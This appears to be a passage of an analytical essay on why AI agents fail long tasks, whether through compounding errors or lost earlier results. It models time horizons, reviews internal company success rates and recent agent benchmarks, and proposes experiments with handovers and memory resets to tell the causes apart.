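Whether an agent can complete a long project by dividing it into shorter pieces depends heavily on checking each piece. For example, a six-month project of 1,040 hours could be divided into 13 pieces of 80 hours. An agent with a 50% chance of getting each piece right would get all 13 right on the first try in about one of every 8,000 projects. With a perfect check after each piece and unlimited retries, it would finish every project, needing an average of 26 attempts in total.

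Someone also has to divide up the project. Cotra suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough that people with no wider understanding of it could do the pieces might take two months. That is about 350 hours of work, more than four times the length of the tasks these agents could reliably do. Planning may also be the part that depends most on accumulated state, because the planner has to know how a change to one piece will affect the others.

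By the same argument, horizons could grow faster than the trend. A colleague of Cotra's at METR proposed measuring long tasks by how long they would take a large team, rather than one person working alone. The two times have been similar for METR's tasks so far. If they diverge for longer tasks, an agent's horizon in solo human time could rise sharply once it can do the separate pieces.

### A model with two half-lives

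A simple model shows what an unsolved memory problem would do to a forecast. It is invented for illustration, and so are all the numbers in it. Suppose that an agent can fail in two independent ways, each at a constant rate. It can make an error on a step, with a half-life of H hours of human work, or lose something it needs, with a half-life of M hours. To complete a task of length t, it has to avoid both:

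S(t) = 2^(−t/H) × 2^(−t/M)

The exponents add up, so the agent's 50% time horizon is:

T = 1 / (1/H + 1/M)

Let H be 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, and let M be 160 hours. The combined horizon starts at 32 hours. The table shows how it changes from there under three assumptions about memory.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H alone | 40 hours | 403 hours | about 4,060 hours |
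| Combined, with M fixed at 160 hours | 32 hours | 115 hours | 154 hours |
| Combined, with M doubling every year | 32 hours | 178 hours | 553 hours |
| Combined, with M doubling every 3.6 months | 32 hours | 323 hours | about 3,250 hours |

With M fixed, the horizon can never exceed 160 hours, however reliable each step becomes. Growth slows gradually. At the start, the combined horizon doubles about every 4.5 months, which would be hard to distinguish from 3.6 months in noisy data. A year later, it doubles about every 13 months.

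The mix of failures changes too. Lost information causes 20% of failures at the start and 72% a year later, even though the agent retains information as well as before. A failure analysis of today's agents can therefore make retention look like a minor problem even if it will soon be the main limit.

The model simplifies a good deal. A Weibull curve with a falling hazard would give different success rates far from the horizon. Longer tasks also don't always need more earlier results, since a long task might use only one figure from its beginning. The model leaves out learning too, which could make the later hours of a project easier than the first.

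### What the measured trend already contains

METR's horizon corresponds to T, because METR records whether agents finish whole tasks. The result already includes any memory failures those tasks cause, so treating it as H and then reducing it for memory failures would count them twice.

A correction is needed only when the work in question depends more on earlier state than METR's tasks do. If the retention half-life is M₁ on the benchmark and M₂ on a job, and the error rate is the same on both, the job's horizon follows from the benchmark's:

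1/T_job = 1/T_benchmark + (1/M₂ − 1/M₁)

If the job is as demanding as the benchmark, the term in brackets is zero and the benchmark's horizon applies unchanged. If the job is less demanding, its horizon is longer.

Suppose the benchmark is the one in the table, with M₁ fixed at 160 hours, and the job causes four times as many memory failures, so that M₂ is 40 hours. The job's horizon starts at 20 hours, compared with 32 on the benchmark. After a year in which only stepwise reliability improves, the job's horizon is 36 hours and the benchmark's is 115. The benchmark's horizon has grown from 1.6 times the job's to about three times, but checking the forecast against the benchmark alone would not reveal this.

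The continued growth in time horizons is some evidence against a low ceiling on METR's tasks. If M had stayed fixed at a few hours, horizons could not have reached a working week. Either agents have become better at retention as they improved in other ways, or the tasks seldom need information that is hard to recover. The first explanation would support forecasts that agents will complete longer jobs, while the second would provide very little evidence about them. METR's results don't distinguish between the two because nobody has measured how much each task depends on earlier work.

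### OpenAI's own research tasks

Work inside AI companies provides a check on the benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well coding agents did the tasks the company's researchers gave them. The table shows the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

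| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents with a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks might be expected to do much better than this on a half-day task. But progress was rapid. If OpenAI's tasks followed a curve as steep as METR's (a β of 0.6), the gains would correspond to a horizon that doubled about every 4.0 months in the shorter band and every 3.3 months in the longer one. This calculation is illustrative, but it suggests that the horizon is much shorter on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's and may be growing at a similar rate.

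The success rates also fell less with task length than they would under a constant error rate. If tasks in the second band take twice as long on average, a 46% success rate in the first implies about 21% in the second (0.46²), but the estimate was 35%. In March, the prediction was 5% and the estimate was 13%. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from something that doesn't grow in proportion to length, such as a misunderstood request or a part the agent can't do. Researchers could also produce this pattern by handing over only the long tasks that look especially suitable.

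Estimated success varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Monitoring may be easier because its warning signs are familiar. Serving code has to fit a large existing system, which could require more context, but it could also be harder to write.

An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives more detail about the method used for the period up to July. An AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out those it was uncertain about. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under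 human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

An agent can meet that definition and still fail many half-day tasks when left alone. A researcher who steps in may be correcting an error, supplying a fact the agent lacked or explaining what the request meant. Only supplying a missing fact would be any kind of restoration test, and the published rates don't separate the three kinds of help.

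### Naam's comparison and the objections to it

Naam takes such data as evidence that forecasts based on benchmarks are far too optimistic. At 80% success, the gaps are 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google for the models each company uses internally. The original AI 2027 scenario was off by factors of 111 and 114.

The gap is even larger for the strongest model available on 1 September. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the METR trend implied.

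This is compatible with the rapid gains in the OpenAI table because the two calculations use different parts of the curve. The table covers tasks on which agents succeed less than half the time, whereas Naam's horizon depends on how often they fail on very short tasks. An agent can improve rapidly on half-day tasks while still failing on a fifth of the brief requests people send it.

Naam discusses three objections. The first is that Naam inferred the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Horizons grow exponentially, so a small error in converting the index could change the ratio a lot, but only a very large error would remove a 33-fold gap.

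Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads when it does most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure can't be converted into a horizon because it isn't a success rate and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI and for redacting the most compelling evidence in METR's assessment.

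The remaining objection, that some tasks are impossible, is potentially the most damaging to a comparison at 80%. An employee might ask for something that the agent has no permission to do, or that can't be done at all. Suppose, for illustration, that 19% of requests are impossible whatever their length, and that the agent has a constant error rate on the others. It then has to succeed on almost 99% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon 18 times shorter, while its 50% horizon shrinks by only about 30%. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon therefore gives a much fairer comparison when some tasks are impossible.

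If the typical tasks in the two bands take three and six hours, a logistic curve through OpenAI's two October success rates crosses 50% at about 2.4 hours, or about a seventeenth of a 40-hour working week. This estimate is crude, and OpenAI's researchers didn't all use the model with the week-long horizon, but it makes it unlikely that a few impossible requests explain the whole gap.

Poor retention alone is also unlikely to explain the gap. In the two-half-life model, if H is 40 hours and the benchmark horizon is 32 hours, the agent would have to lose something essential in half of all one-hour tasks to produce a 33-fold gap. Agents often overlook earlier facts in tests designed to detect this, but such frequent losses would be surprising in short coding tasks where most of the information is in files.

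### Other reasons why real work may be harder

At least four explanations would fit the internal data, and more than one could apply:

- The agent starts without context that its human colleagues have, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design.
- The person who sets the task has a vague goal, or one that becomes clear only on seeing the first attempt.
- The standard is stricter. A run that needs one human hint doesn't count as a success, and a result that would pass an automatic test may still not be good enough to use.
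- People change what they delegate as agents improve.

The first explanation is closest to the memory argument, but it concerns work done before the task began, often by someone else. Better notes during the task wouldn't help unless the agent could also see the team's past decisions. Giving the agent a long record of those decisions might fix the problem without improving the model.

Vague goals require judgment instead. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the company's sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But agents did help produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent with a perfect memory could still make poor research choices if it couldn't tell which results mattered.

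Changes in delegation could distort the trend in either direction. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks suit an agent. For example, if the success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, a hypothetical researcher who began by delegating only serving code, and later made monitoring 39% of the tasks, would see overall success rise from 25% to 46% with no change in the agents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

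### Which forecasts depend on the cause?

Knowing why agents fail matters little for forecasts about bounded tasks that a program can check, such as fixing a bug with a good set of tests. If the tasks resemble the benchmark's, the measured trend already reflects their demands on memory. Being wrong about the cause of failure also distorts a forecast less when the task is short.

The table uses the two-half-life model to show how quickly this changes. It gives illustrative success rates after one year, first with the retention half-life fixed at 160 hours and then with it doubling every 3.6 months.

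| Length of task | Memory doesn't improve | Memory improves as fast as reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 95% | 98% |
| 40 hours | 79% | 92% |
| 1,040 hours (six months) | 0.2% | 11% |

The two assumptions give nearly the same chance of success for a day's work. For a six-month project done in one go, success is about 60 times as likely under one as under the other. Frequent checks could keep the project from failing under either assumption, but only if it can be split into parts that someone can check separately.

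Cotra's forecast of a 100-hour horizon depends only slightly on the split between reliability at each step and the ability to use earlier work, because it concerns the kind of tasks METR already measures. The forecast that AI will take over all of AI research and the AI Futures Project's prediction about a superhuman AI researcher depend on it much more. A company that replaced its whole research staff would lose the people who remember why past experiments failed and notice when a new result changes the plan, so its agents would have to do this as well as the separate tasks.

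Forecasts of faster research depend less on the answer, because people can supply what the agents lack. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the historical rate of improvement on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI, although it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. Anthropic's researchers still set the goals and connected one piece of work with the next, so agents could speed up research considerably before they can carry out a long project on their own.

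## Which task designs would tell the causes apart?

To find out why agents fail, researchers can change one thing about a task, keep the rest the same and see whether success changes. Five designs would do this:

- The agent does the same steps with and without links between them.
- The agent continues from a correct history instead of its own.
- A fresh agent takes over midway with full records, brief notes or nothing.
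- The agent does a series of related tasks with its memory kept or erased.
- People do the same tasks, with the same handovers and resets.

The table shows what each cause of failure predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Design | Errors add up | Earlier results get lost | The agent doesn't learn | One part is too hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with and without links | Same success, if the steps are equally hard | Linked steps go worse, especially in long tasks | Earlier steps don't make later ones easier | Both versions fail at the same part |
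| Correct history | Inherited mistakes disappear, but new ones keep coming | Large gain if the history contains the lost result | Little change | The agent still fails at the same part |
| Handover midway | Full records, notes and nothing give similar results | Success depends on what the records contain | The original agent does no better than a fresh one that has the same facts | Every agent fails at the same part |
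| Series of related tasks | Same success with memory kept or erased | The agent fails tasks that need an earlier fact, even with memory kept | No improvement over the series | The agent fails every task that contains that part |
| People | Handovers cost people and agents equally little | Staying on a task helps people more than it helps agents | People improve over the series and agents don't | People get past the part that stops agents |

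None of the agent studies below gave people the same handovers as the agents, so this design is a proposal. Researchers have tried the other four designs, at least in part.

### The same steps with and without links

*R-Horizon* (2025) links separate maths problems by replacing a number in each problem after the first with a formula based on the previous answer. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem contains the number 50, the linked version replaces 50 with "the previous answer plus 38". A model that solved the first problem faces the same second problem as before, plus one easy addition. A chain counts as correct only if every answer is right, and the paper compares the pass rate on chains with the pass rates on the separate problems multiplied together.

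Under this strict scoring, linking the problems doesn't change the score of a model that only makes random slips, because one wrong answer fails the whole chain whether or not later problems use it. If each answer were scored separately, the model would score lower on linked problems, because one slip would spoil every answer that depends on it.

Models may still do worse on a linked chain than the multiplied pass rates predict. *h1* (2025) uses p for the accuracy on a single problem and accounts for the extra loss with σ, the chance that the model's working record of earlier results is still correct. If σ falls as chains grow, a model can fail long chains even when p is close to 1. But a chain puts more problems in front of the model at once, so a fair test also needs unlinked problems in one prompt.

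Zhao ran a comparison of this kind with Qwen3-8B, using tasks of 24 and 48 calculations. In the unlinked version, each calculation already contained the value it needed. Lengthening the task reduced the share of runs with no errors in the first 24 calculations by 9.5 percentage points in the linked version and by about 3.6 points in the unlinked one. The difference is 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 11.3).

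The experiment is inconclusive about whether links increase the loss caused by length, because the result reverses when Zhao measures that loss in odds instead of percentage points. This can happen when one version starts out almost perfect. As an illustration, a fall from 99.9% to 96.3% is only 3.6 points, but it cuts the odds of success from 999:1 to about 26:1. A fall from 90% to 80.5% is 9.5 points, but it only cuts the odds from 9:1 to about 4:1. A better experiment would start both versions at about the same success rate.

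*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic work. The researchers are at Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. They tested 19 models on 241 separate subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading, and on chains of up to 20 subtasks within one simulated service. In some chains, an early subtask creates an identifier that a later one needs.

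The models passed 92.9% of the separate subtasks and 74.4% of the 20-subtask chains, excluding two services where no model passed the full chain. Multiplying the separate pass rates, which assumes independent errors, predicts a chain pass rate of only 41.4%, far below the actual rate.

Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain's score depends on its last subtask and any earlier subtasks that the last one needs, so an agent could skip many of the others. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls. Agents that handled the early parts of a service also tended to handle the later parts, which would keep failures from compounding.

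Of the 219 failed runs on these chains, 169 left the service in the correct state and failed only because the agent reported its answer wrongly. Two services accounted for 167 of them. Errors that build up with chain length would be spread more evenly across services, so these failures look more like a difficulty specific to certain tasks.

### Replacing the agent's own history

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working on their own earlier code with agents working on correct code. It divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent addition to the software, with 109 dependencies between them. In the continuous version, the agent builds one milestone after another in the same code. In the independent version, it starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point.

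Milestone scoring gives partial credit and shows where a long job went wrong. Here it combines two measures:

- Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass.
- Precision is (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), where "fixed" counts the new tests that pass and "broken" counts the old tests that stop passing.

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. Suppose a milestone has 17 required tests, and the agent makes 12 of them pass but breaks 12 old ones. Its recall is 71%, its precision 52% and its score 60%.

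Leading models scored above 80% on independent milestones but no higher than 38% on continuous ones. The best agent passed every test on only 13% of continuous milestones. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%. Recall grew steadily through the sequence, but precision levelled off. The agents could still add features, but they kept breaking old ones, and those faults carried over into later milestones.

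Earlier work also helped the agents. Midway through the sequences, four representative agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than they did on the same milestones in isolation, apparently because they had already worked with the code. Near the end they needed more, because they spent longer dealing with accumulated errors.

In the independent version, Deng and colleagues gave the agent correct code but also removed its record of earlier work, so the gap between the two versions doesn't measure retention alone. Separating the effects of these two changes would take four versions: the agent's own code with and without its record, and the correct code with and without its record.

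*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) covers one of the missing combinations, the agent's own code without the record of how it was written. At each stage of a problem, the agent sees its existing program and the new requirements, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. There are 36 programming problems, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, then smarter searches, and later three more languages. If it ties the tool too closely to Python at the start, it has to rewrite much of it later.

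No agent got through every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test on 14.8% of stages. Leaving out the tests carried over from earlier stages raised this to 28.1%, so on about 13% of stages the new features worked but an old one didn't. The code also got harder to extend. Complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant code grew in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues didn't measure how much the reset hurt performance, which would require testing whether agents do better with their earlier conversations.

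Researchers can also correct only the record of earlier steps. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) gave models a correct history before every turn and found that extra training improved every model. When the same models worked from their own histories, they still failed nearly every task that needed tools. *When History Lies* (2026) tested the same next action after an original, a misleading and a corrected history. Misleading histories led models to take wrong actions in cases they otherwise handled correctly.

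*LUMINA* (2026) can give the agent the current state, a plan, both or neither. When it supplies the state, it can also delete the earlier steps from the record. Comparing the six resulting combinations shows whether the agent struggles more with tracking the state, with planning or with the length of the record.

Restoring an error-free history won't help an agent that would make the same bad choice again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* had a Claude model read the full records of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its first fault. The model judged that restoring the agent to its state just before that fault would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy the restored agent would have followed again. Rerunning the agents from those restored states would be a stronger test than judging from the records.

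### A fresh agent taking over midway

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent and had a new agent finish the job. They used 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks that take people between 15 minutes and four hours. Qwen3.6-27B started each task, and they stopped it at up to three points: after its first change to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This produced 181 handovers.

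At each handover, the new agent received the partly edited code with the full record of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, structured notes or nothing else. The structured notes had fixed headings for items such as changed files, test results and remaining uncertainties. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the median number of actions and tool results in brackets.

| What the new agent received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Devstral Small 2 |
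|---|---|---|---|
| Edited code only | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| Code and full record | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| Code and summary | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
| Code and structured notes | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

New agents with the full record needed less than half as many actions and tool results as those with only the code, but the record had a smaller effect on whether they succeeded. Notes and summaries clearly raised the success rate only for Devstral.

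The overall rates also understate how hard it was to take over unfinished work, because in 61 of the 181 handovers the code already solved the task and the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 handovers where the work was unfinished but nothing had broken, agents with only the code succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, depending on the model. The most helpful kind of record raised that rate to between 24% and 28%.

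Records helped most after a failed test, when they raised success by up to 13 points for Qwen and 19 for Devstral. The edited code doesn't show which test failed or why the first agent made its change. These tasks therefore depend partly on information from earlier work that isn't in the files, although agents can often make up for the missing information with extra work.

The study used fairly small open models, and in all four versions a new agent took over. A fifth version, in which the original agent continues, would show how much the handover itself lowers performance. If the original agent did no better than a new agent with the full record, its experience would have given it nothing beyond what the record contains.

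The same handover can be a much harsher test in another field, as Chen and colleagues found with web searches.

### Keeping or erasing memory between tasks

A series of related tasks can test retention or learning, depending on what the tasks share. Mishra and Mishra test retention, because each dependent task needs a particular fact from an earlier session. A test of learning would keep the method but change all the facts, so that the agent could not reuse old answers but could still benefit from experience.

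*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It has 128 phone tasks, arranged in 64 pairs. The two tasks in each pair use similar apps and make similar demands but differ in their details. In one task, the agent finds an apartment, looks up a company's address, works out the commute and writes up the result in a notes app. The agent gets up to three attempts at each task, and the phone returns to its starting state each time. The paper reports that long-term memory improved learning across sessions by 21.9 percentage points.

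The paired task tests learning more strictly than another attempt at the same task, because a stored answer no longer works. The agent whose memory is erased should get as many attempts as the one that keeps its memory. EBR-bench, which uses repeated board games, avoids the problem of stored answers by starting every game afresh.

### Giving people the same handovers

Researchers can't reset a person's memory, so they would have to hand the task to someone new instead. One group of skilled workers would complete a task without interruption. In each of the other groups, a colleague would take over halfway and get either the full record, brief notes or only the files. Agents would do the same tasks under the same conditions.

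If human newcomers with only the files lose as much time as fresh agents, the job probably depends on knowledge that nobody wrote down. If the newcomers recover quickly and the agents don't, the agents are worse at working out what happened. If people who stay on the task do much better than newcomers, but agents that stay on do no better than fresh ones, the agents are getting too little from their own experience.

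METR's contractors were much slower than the maintainers of its code, which suggests that newcomers could be at a large disadvantage. But the contractors started new jobs rather than taking over half-finished ones. Orlanski and colleagues compared their agents' code with 473 human-written projects and found it 2.3 times as redundant. That study compared code quality between different programs, and nobody interrupted the human developers or replaced them halfway through.

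### Two task lengths and two levels of dependence

A single experiment can test whether making a task longer lowers success more when its steps depend on earlier results. Suppose an agent processes either 20 or 40 customer orders and has to get every one right. In the unlinked version, each order contains all the information needed to process it. In the linked version, some orders refer to earlier results, such as "apply the discount you worked out for order 7". The table gives invented success rates for three kinds of agent.

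| The agent's problem | 20 orders, unlinked | 40 orders, unlinked | 20 orders, linked | 40 orders, linked | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips only | 77.5% | 60% | 77.5% | 60% | 0 points |
| Slips, and every linked order is a little harder | 77.5% | 60% | 70% | 49% | 3.5 points |
| Slips, and earlier results get lost as they build up | 77.5% | 60% | 75% | 40% | 17.5 points |

Length alone or links alone could cause a low score on the 40 linked orders, so that score isn't enough to show that the agent lost earlier results. The extra loss when length and links increase together is the signal. In the bottom row, doubling the length lowers the score by 35 points with links and 17.5 without them, so the extra loss is 17.5 points.

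Links can reduce success slightly more on the long task than on the short one even when the agent loses none of its earlier work. In the middle row, links raise the error rate by the same amount on every order, and a higher error rate lowers success more over a longer task. If the error rate stays constant, doubling the length of the short linked task should square its success rate. In the middle row, 0.70² is 49%, exactly the long task's rate. In the bottom row, 0.75² is 56%, but the agent manages only 40%. The 16-point gap suggests a problem that grows with the amount of earlier work.

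If, by contrast, agents learned from the early orders and found the linked ones easier, lengthening the task would hurt performance less with links than without them. The experiment also needs to run each task several times, to distinguish random mistakes from failures caused by an obstacle in some of the orders.

### How many runs does it take?

Testing whether an agent's true success rate is 60% in one condition and 40% in another takes about 97 independent runs per condition. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The usual formula is:

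n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of runs in each condition.
- p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates.
- p̄ is their average.

Smaller differences need many more runs. Telling 60% from 50% takes nearly 390 per condition.

In the example above, 97 runs would be enough to compare the 40 linked orders with the 40 unlinked ones. Detecting the extra loss of 17.5 points would take about 216 runs in each of the four conditions, or 864 in total, because all four success rates are uncertain.

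Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Wan and colleagues ran each model on the 20-subtask chains five times in each of 11 simulated services, for a total of 55 runs. They estimate that treating these runs as independent would make the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of its runs, with a 90% interval from 45.5% to 90.9%. KC and Budathoki's 181 handovers also came from only 75 tasks.

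If an experiment runs each task m times and the correlation between those runs is ρ, the required number of runs grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, for example, the factor is 3.5, so the 97 runs become about 340 per condition, spread over 57 tasks. Using the same tasks in every condition recovers some precision, because results can then be compared within each task.

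### Other explanations for the same results

Linking steps can make each one harder even if the agent remembers everything. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested models on two-part household tasks. One model completed 71% of tasks that involved putting away two objects, but no more than 19% of any type of task that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The paper attributes the difference to the required order, though heating an object also takes different actions from moving one. *R-Horizon*'s method isolates the effect of linking steps better because it leaves each problem almost unchanged.

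A longer history adds text as well as information. In Zhao's test, longer lists of numbers in the prompt lowered the score on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, and asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3. A change in the instructions offset 3.3 points of the loss. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that padding the context lowered success at every task length but didn't make it fall faster as tasks grew. The kind of text may explain the difference, because Zhao's model had to find its place in the longer lists. Mehrotra and colleagues controlled for added text by restoring either the missing result or an irrelevant one of the same length.

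Files can serve as memory, so clearing an agent's context may not erase much. Even KC and Budathoki's agents with no record inherited the edited code. *CliffCompaction* (2026) found that GLM-5.1 did as well on SWE-bench Verified with its context capped at 32,000 tokens as with its full history, and Kimi K2.6 did as well with a cap of 16,000. An experiment on retention should therefore record which earlier results the files contain. It could also test agents with their notes and scratch files removed, although a real worker would normally keep them.

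A model may have been trained on the type of task or even its answers. Deng and colleagues used well-known projects, and a model may have seen those projects' later code. It could then supply a missing detail from training and appear to have remembered it from earlier in the task. Newly generated tasks reduce this risk only temporarily. Wan and colleagues have published their answer keys and more than 44,000 records of runs, so later models could be trained on them.

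### Adapting an existing suite

Adding labels and handovers to an existing suite would take less work than designing a new one. Each task needs labels for how many earlier results its later steps use, how far back those results are, and whether the files contain them. In METR's suite, later steps in the crosswords would use many earlier results that are in the files, while debugging tasks would also depend on results that aren't.

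One way to find these links may be to use Wan and colleagues' quality check. Wherever a late subtask is supposed to depend on an earlier one, they skip all the earlier subtasks and run the correct solution to the late one. If the solution still works, the late subtask doesn't depend on the earlier one.

*When to Use Subagents* (2026) labels the dependencies between steps in an agent's run. It counts a step as dependent on an earlier one if removing the earlier step would lead to an error or a retry. In a run from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, many steps depended on much earlier ones. But the labels describe only one agent's run, and another agent might solve the same task with fewer dependencies.

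Labelling may show that a suite has too few suitable tasks. Liu and colleagues found that only 5.2% to 11.8% of the tasks in existing phone-agent benchmarks involved memory. Adding handovers to tasks that don't involve memory would reveal little about retention.

KC and Budathoki's method could then set the handover points, because it finds stopping points in the agent's own logs and doesn't need the official solution. Researchers would run each task with the original agent continuing, and with a fresh agent given either the full record, notes or only the files. If the losses were concentrated in tasks labelled as having hidden links, poor retention would be the likely cause. Equal losses across all tasks would suggest another effect of the handover, such as a new agent spending its time rereading the code.

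Costs vary enormously with realism. On Wan and colleagues' 20-subtask chains, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.17 per run, so 864 runs would cost roughly $150. Deng and colleagues spent an average of $88 per project with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. At that price, 864 runs would cost about $76,000, and seven projects are far too few for the comparison anyway. People would cost more still. Two conditions with 97 eight-hour attempts each would take 1,552 hours, well over half the time that METR's workers spent on its entire original suite. (These totals are illustrative.)

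The tasks that are easier to build are also less like real work. A generated chain has a known set of links, while an employee often has to discover what matters. Wan and colleagues found 18 combinations of service and chain length that no model passed, and in all 18 the grader checked steps that the short instructions didn't mention. Deng and colleagues had an AI agent write their requirements from the finished code and had experts check them. These requirements average 1,348 words per milestone, which is more guidance than many developers get.

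An experiment with generated tasks could come first because it is easier to run. It would use hundreds of tasks at two lengths and two levels of dependence on earlier work. A smaller set of real projects, with handovers at natural stopping points, could then show whether the same problem appears when nobody has marked in advance which steps depend on earlier ones.
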